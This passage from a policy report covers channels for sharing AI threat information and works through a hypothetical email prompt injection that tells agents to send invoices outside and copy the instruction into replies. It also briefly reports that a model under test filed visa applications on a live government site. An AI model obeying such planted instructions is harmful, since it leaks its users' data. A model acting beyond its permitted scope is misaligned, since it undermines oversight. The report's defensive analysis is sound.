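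If Hugging Face had been able to send fingerprints of the stolen credentials to the main AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI's software might have found the match four days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, but an earlier match could have protected another company if the agents had still been running. Earlier detection would have helped more, since OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the main attack began, and the company has admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

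### The channels so far

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that the AI industry supports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its director Meserole (2026) told Congress in June. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
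- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and indicators of those attempts
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improvements to their safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and hacking requests that could have either harmless or harmful purposes. The update gives no figures for how quickly reports reach other members and mentions no software that acts on them automatically. The agreement may therefore serve more for exchanging research than for urgent warnings. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other leading AI developers.

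Members began using the Forum against distillation in April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relies on Bloomberg's reporting. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. This takes weeks or months, but its operators can adapt quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

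Developers also publish reports on misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including hacking and fraud, that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case Anthropic banned the accounts, and it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. The report came out on 10 September, when the oldest cases were about nine months old. Readers can learn the attackers' methods from it, but the addresses and accounts are probably long out of use.

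The bans themselves have to be much faster. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, closing accounts as it went. One group in the 2026 report took 2,100 access tokens from 40 companies' cloud accounts in 34 hours, according to CyberScoop. If the group worked at an even pace, a ban after six hours would have spared 33 of the companies, while a ban after ten days would have spared none. A banned attacker can also move to another developer's model, which is the best reason for developers to warn one another.

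The US government already has a contact point at CISA, which published a playbook in January for companies that want to report AI security incidents and weaknesses voluntarily (CISA, 2025). The playbook also describes what the agency does with the reports. A second route is still being designed. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process.

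On 12 November the task force was still discussing standards for these reports and had not adopted a rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, which already works with power companies and hospitals, has been absent from the public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with such organizations without CISA.

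The proposed AI-ISAC would cover threats to AI security. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and a Commerce Department center that works on AI standards to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not say when it would be ready, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centers instead. As one of those centers, IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, but a new center would start without members or the trust that makes them act quickly.

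The last channel would connect governments. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi ended their summit that week without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November Bessent was still describing the channel as planned, and nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

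A channel between governments would probably be too slow to stop an attack, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, an early message could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an act of the US government.

| Channel | What it carries | How fast | Do receivers act automatically? | Status |
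|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | No times given | No sign of it | In use since 2025 |
| Company misuse reports | Methods of banned users | Months | No, people read them | In use |
| CISA's AI playbook | AI security incidents and weaknesses | Depends on the sender | Probably not | In use since 2025 |
| White House task force process | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | "Immediately", if developers comply | Undecided | In design |
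| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI security | Undecided | Undecided | Proposal |
| US-China channel | Serious AI incidents | "Prompt" warnings | Undecided | Planned |

### What holds sharing back

Competition law makes companies careful about what they share, because rivals who discuss which customers to refuse or when to release a product can look like a cartel. Members of the Frontier Model Forum and their lawyers spent about a year defining what they could share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. That preparation was useful because nobody has to negotiate the scope during an attack.

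The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, but its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Even if Congress renews it, the law may not cover everything AI developers want to share. A stolen credential is clearly a sign of a cyberattack, but a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous advice may not be.

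Privacy is a problem because a malicious instruction usually arrives inside somebody's email or document. To show it to another company, a developer might have to copy a customer's private text, which a contract or privacy law may forbid. The developer could send a fingerprint of the text instead, but the fingerprint stops matching if the attacker changes one word. It would be better to have a standing rule that lets staff extract the instruction and send only that.

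A warning can also give away commercial secrets. A list of prompts that get past a filter shows a competitor where the filter is weak, and a report about a dangerous ability reveals that an unreleased model has it. The Forum's agreement includes intellectual property protections, but a company can still hold back whatever would embarrass it most.

Some findings are too dangerous to share widely. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

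The warning is still useful because organizations can switch to NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards without knowing what is wrong with their present systems. Those standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

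Because the findings are secret, outsiders cannot check them or use them to decide which systems to fix first. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets before the statement appeared. The companies also had time to be careful, because they saw no immediate threat to the public. If criminals were already using such a weakness, defenders would need details within hours to recognize the attack, and withholding them would be much harder to justify.

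### A malicious instruction that spreads between agents

A hypothetical case shows how the different defenses could work together. At 9:00 one morning, a company's AI agent reads an email with hidden instructions to send recent invoices to an outside address and to copy the instructions into all its replies. Of the agents that would obey, 60 percent run on models hosted by one developer, 30 percent on models hosted by a second, and 10 percent on open models on companies' own computers.

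Suppose an outbreak starts with one infected agent, and each infected agent at first infects two others an hour. The number of infected agents then doubles about every 21 minutes, passing 50 after two hours and 2,900 after four. The outbreak dies out only if each agent infects fewer than one other on average before its owner disconnects it. Owners would therefore have to disconnect infected agents within 30 minutes on average, which few companies could do.

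Suppose the first developer notices the same text in many customers' accounts and filters it out. Agents on its models stop obeying the text, and the rate for the remaining agents falls to 0.8 an hour, which gives their owners 75 minutes. If the second developer blocks the text too, the rate falls to 0.2 and owners have five hours. If permission limits also keep half of the remaining agents from writing to other companies, owners have ten hours, and even the credit union's 410 minutes would be fast enough. The filters and limits don't recover invoices that agents have already sent.

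| Time | Who acts | What happens | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The company that runs the agent | Permission limits stop the agent from writing to strangers | Yes, where companies set them |
| Minutes | The first developer | It filters out the text and suspends the sender's account | Yes, if the developer notices |
| Within an hour | The second developer | Its software receives the text, tests it and blocks it | Proposal |
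| Hours | ISACs and suppliers | They warn companies that run open models | Yes, but often too slow |
| Days | Regulators | They receive reports of serious harm | Partly; New York's rule starts in January 2027 |
| Months | Developers and standards bodies | They publish tests and safer default settings | Partly; the SAFE exchange is a proposal |

Exchanging the hidden text within the hour is the most valuable missing part, because it cuts the rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The Forum's agreement already lets members share this text, but they would still need a format that software can read and an agreement that the receiver will act without waiting for a lawyer or an analyst. The second developer could test the text several times on an isolated copy of its own model, since a model does not follow an instruction every time. It would also need to block only the instruction, because an attacker could put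 the hidden text next to a bank's standard email footer to try to get the bank's mail blocked too.

A company that runs an open model has no developer to do this for it. Its own staff have to receive the warning, find the agent and disconnect it within the five hours the two developers have gained.
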